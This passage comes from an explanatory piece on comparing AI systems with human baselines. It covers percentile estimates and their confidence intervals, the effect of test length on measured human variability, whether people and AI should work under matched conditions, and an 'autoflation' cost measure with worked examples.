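Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a machine's percentile among human participants, which avoids choosing one person or one average as the baseline. This suits forecasters and governments, who want to know how much of a population a machine can outperform and how fast that share is growing. But a precise estimate requires many participants. If a machine outscores 40 of 50 participants, the 95% confidence interval for its percentile runs from about 67 to 89. If it outscores 800 of 1,000, the interval runs from 77 to 82.

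Each person also has to answer enough questions, because a short test makes people look more varied in ability than they are. Suppose everyone in a population would get 80% right in the long run, while the machine would get 85%. If each person answers only 25 questions, luck spreads their scores out, and about 23% of them will score above 85%. The machine then appears to be at the 77th percentile, even though it is better than everyone in the population.

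### Whether the conditions should match

Testing people and AI systems under identical conditions can be unfair to either side. Microsoft's diagnosis study banned reference materials, which mainly hurt the doctors. For SuperGLUE, identical conditions would have made little sense, because workers could hardly have studied the 9,427 practice questions the systems trained on, and the systems of 2019 would have learned little from the 30 that workers were given.

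Making an AI work the way people do can also lower its score. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index in two ways. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked by typing commands, and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. The difference is only four projects against two, so it could be due to chance, but they also take it as a sign that models of the time could not make full use of a screen. Requiring the agent to use the freelancer's software the way the freelancer did would have tested its handling of menus along with its ability to do the job.

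One solution is to let each side work in its own way and compare what the client pays. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure they call *autoflation*, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all the projects when the client always uses the cheapest method that succeeds:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method) / (total cost using only people).

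If freelancers charge $200 for one project and $800 for another, and an AI can complete only the first, for $20, the total cost of both projects falls from $1,000 to $820, an autoflation of 18%.

The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A real client would not know in advance which project the AI could do. If the client paid $20 for a useless attempt at the second project before hiring the freelancer, the saving would fall to 16%. The client would also have to check both pieces of work. If an expert charged $60 an hour and took an hour to check each one, the saving would fall further, to 4%.
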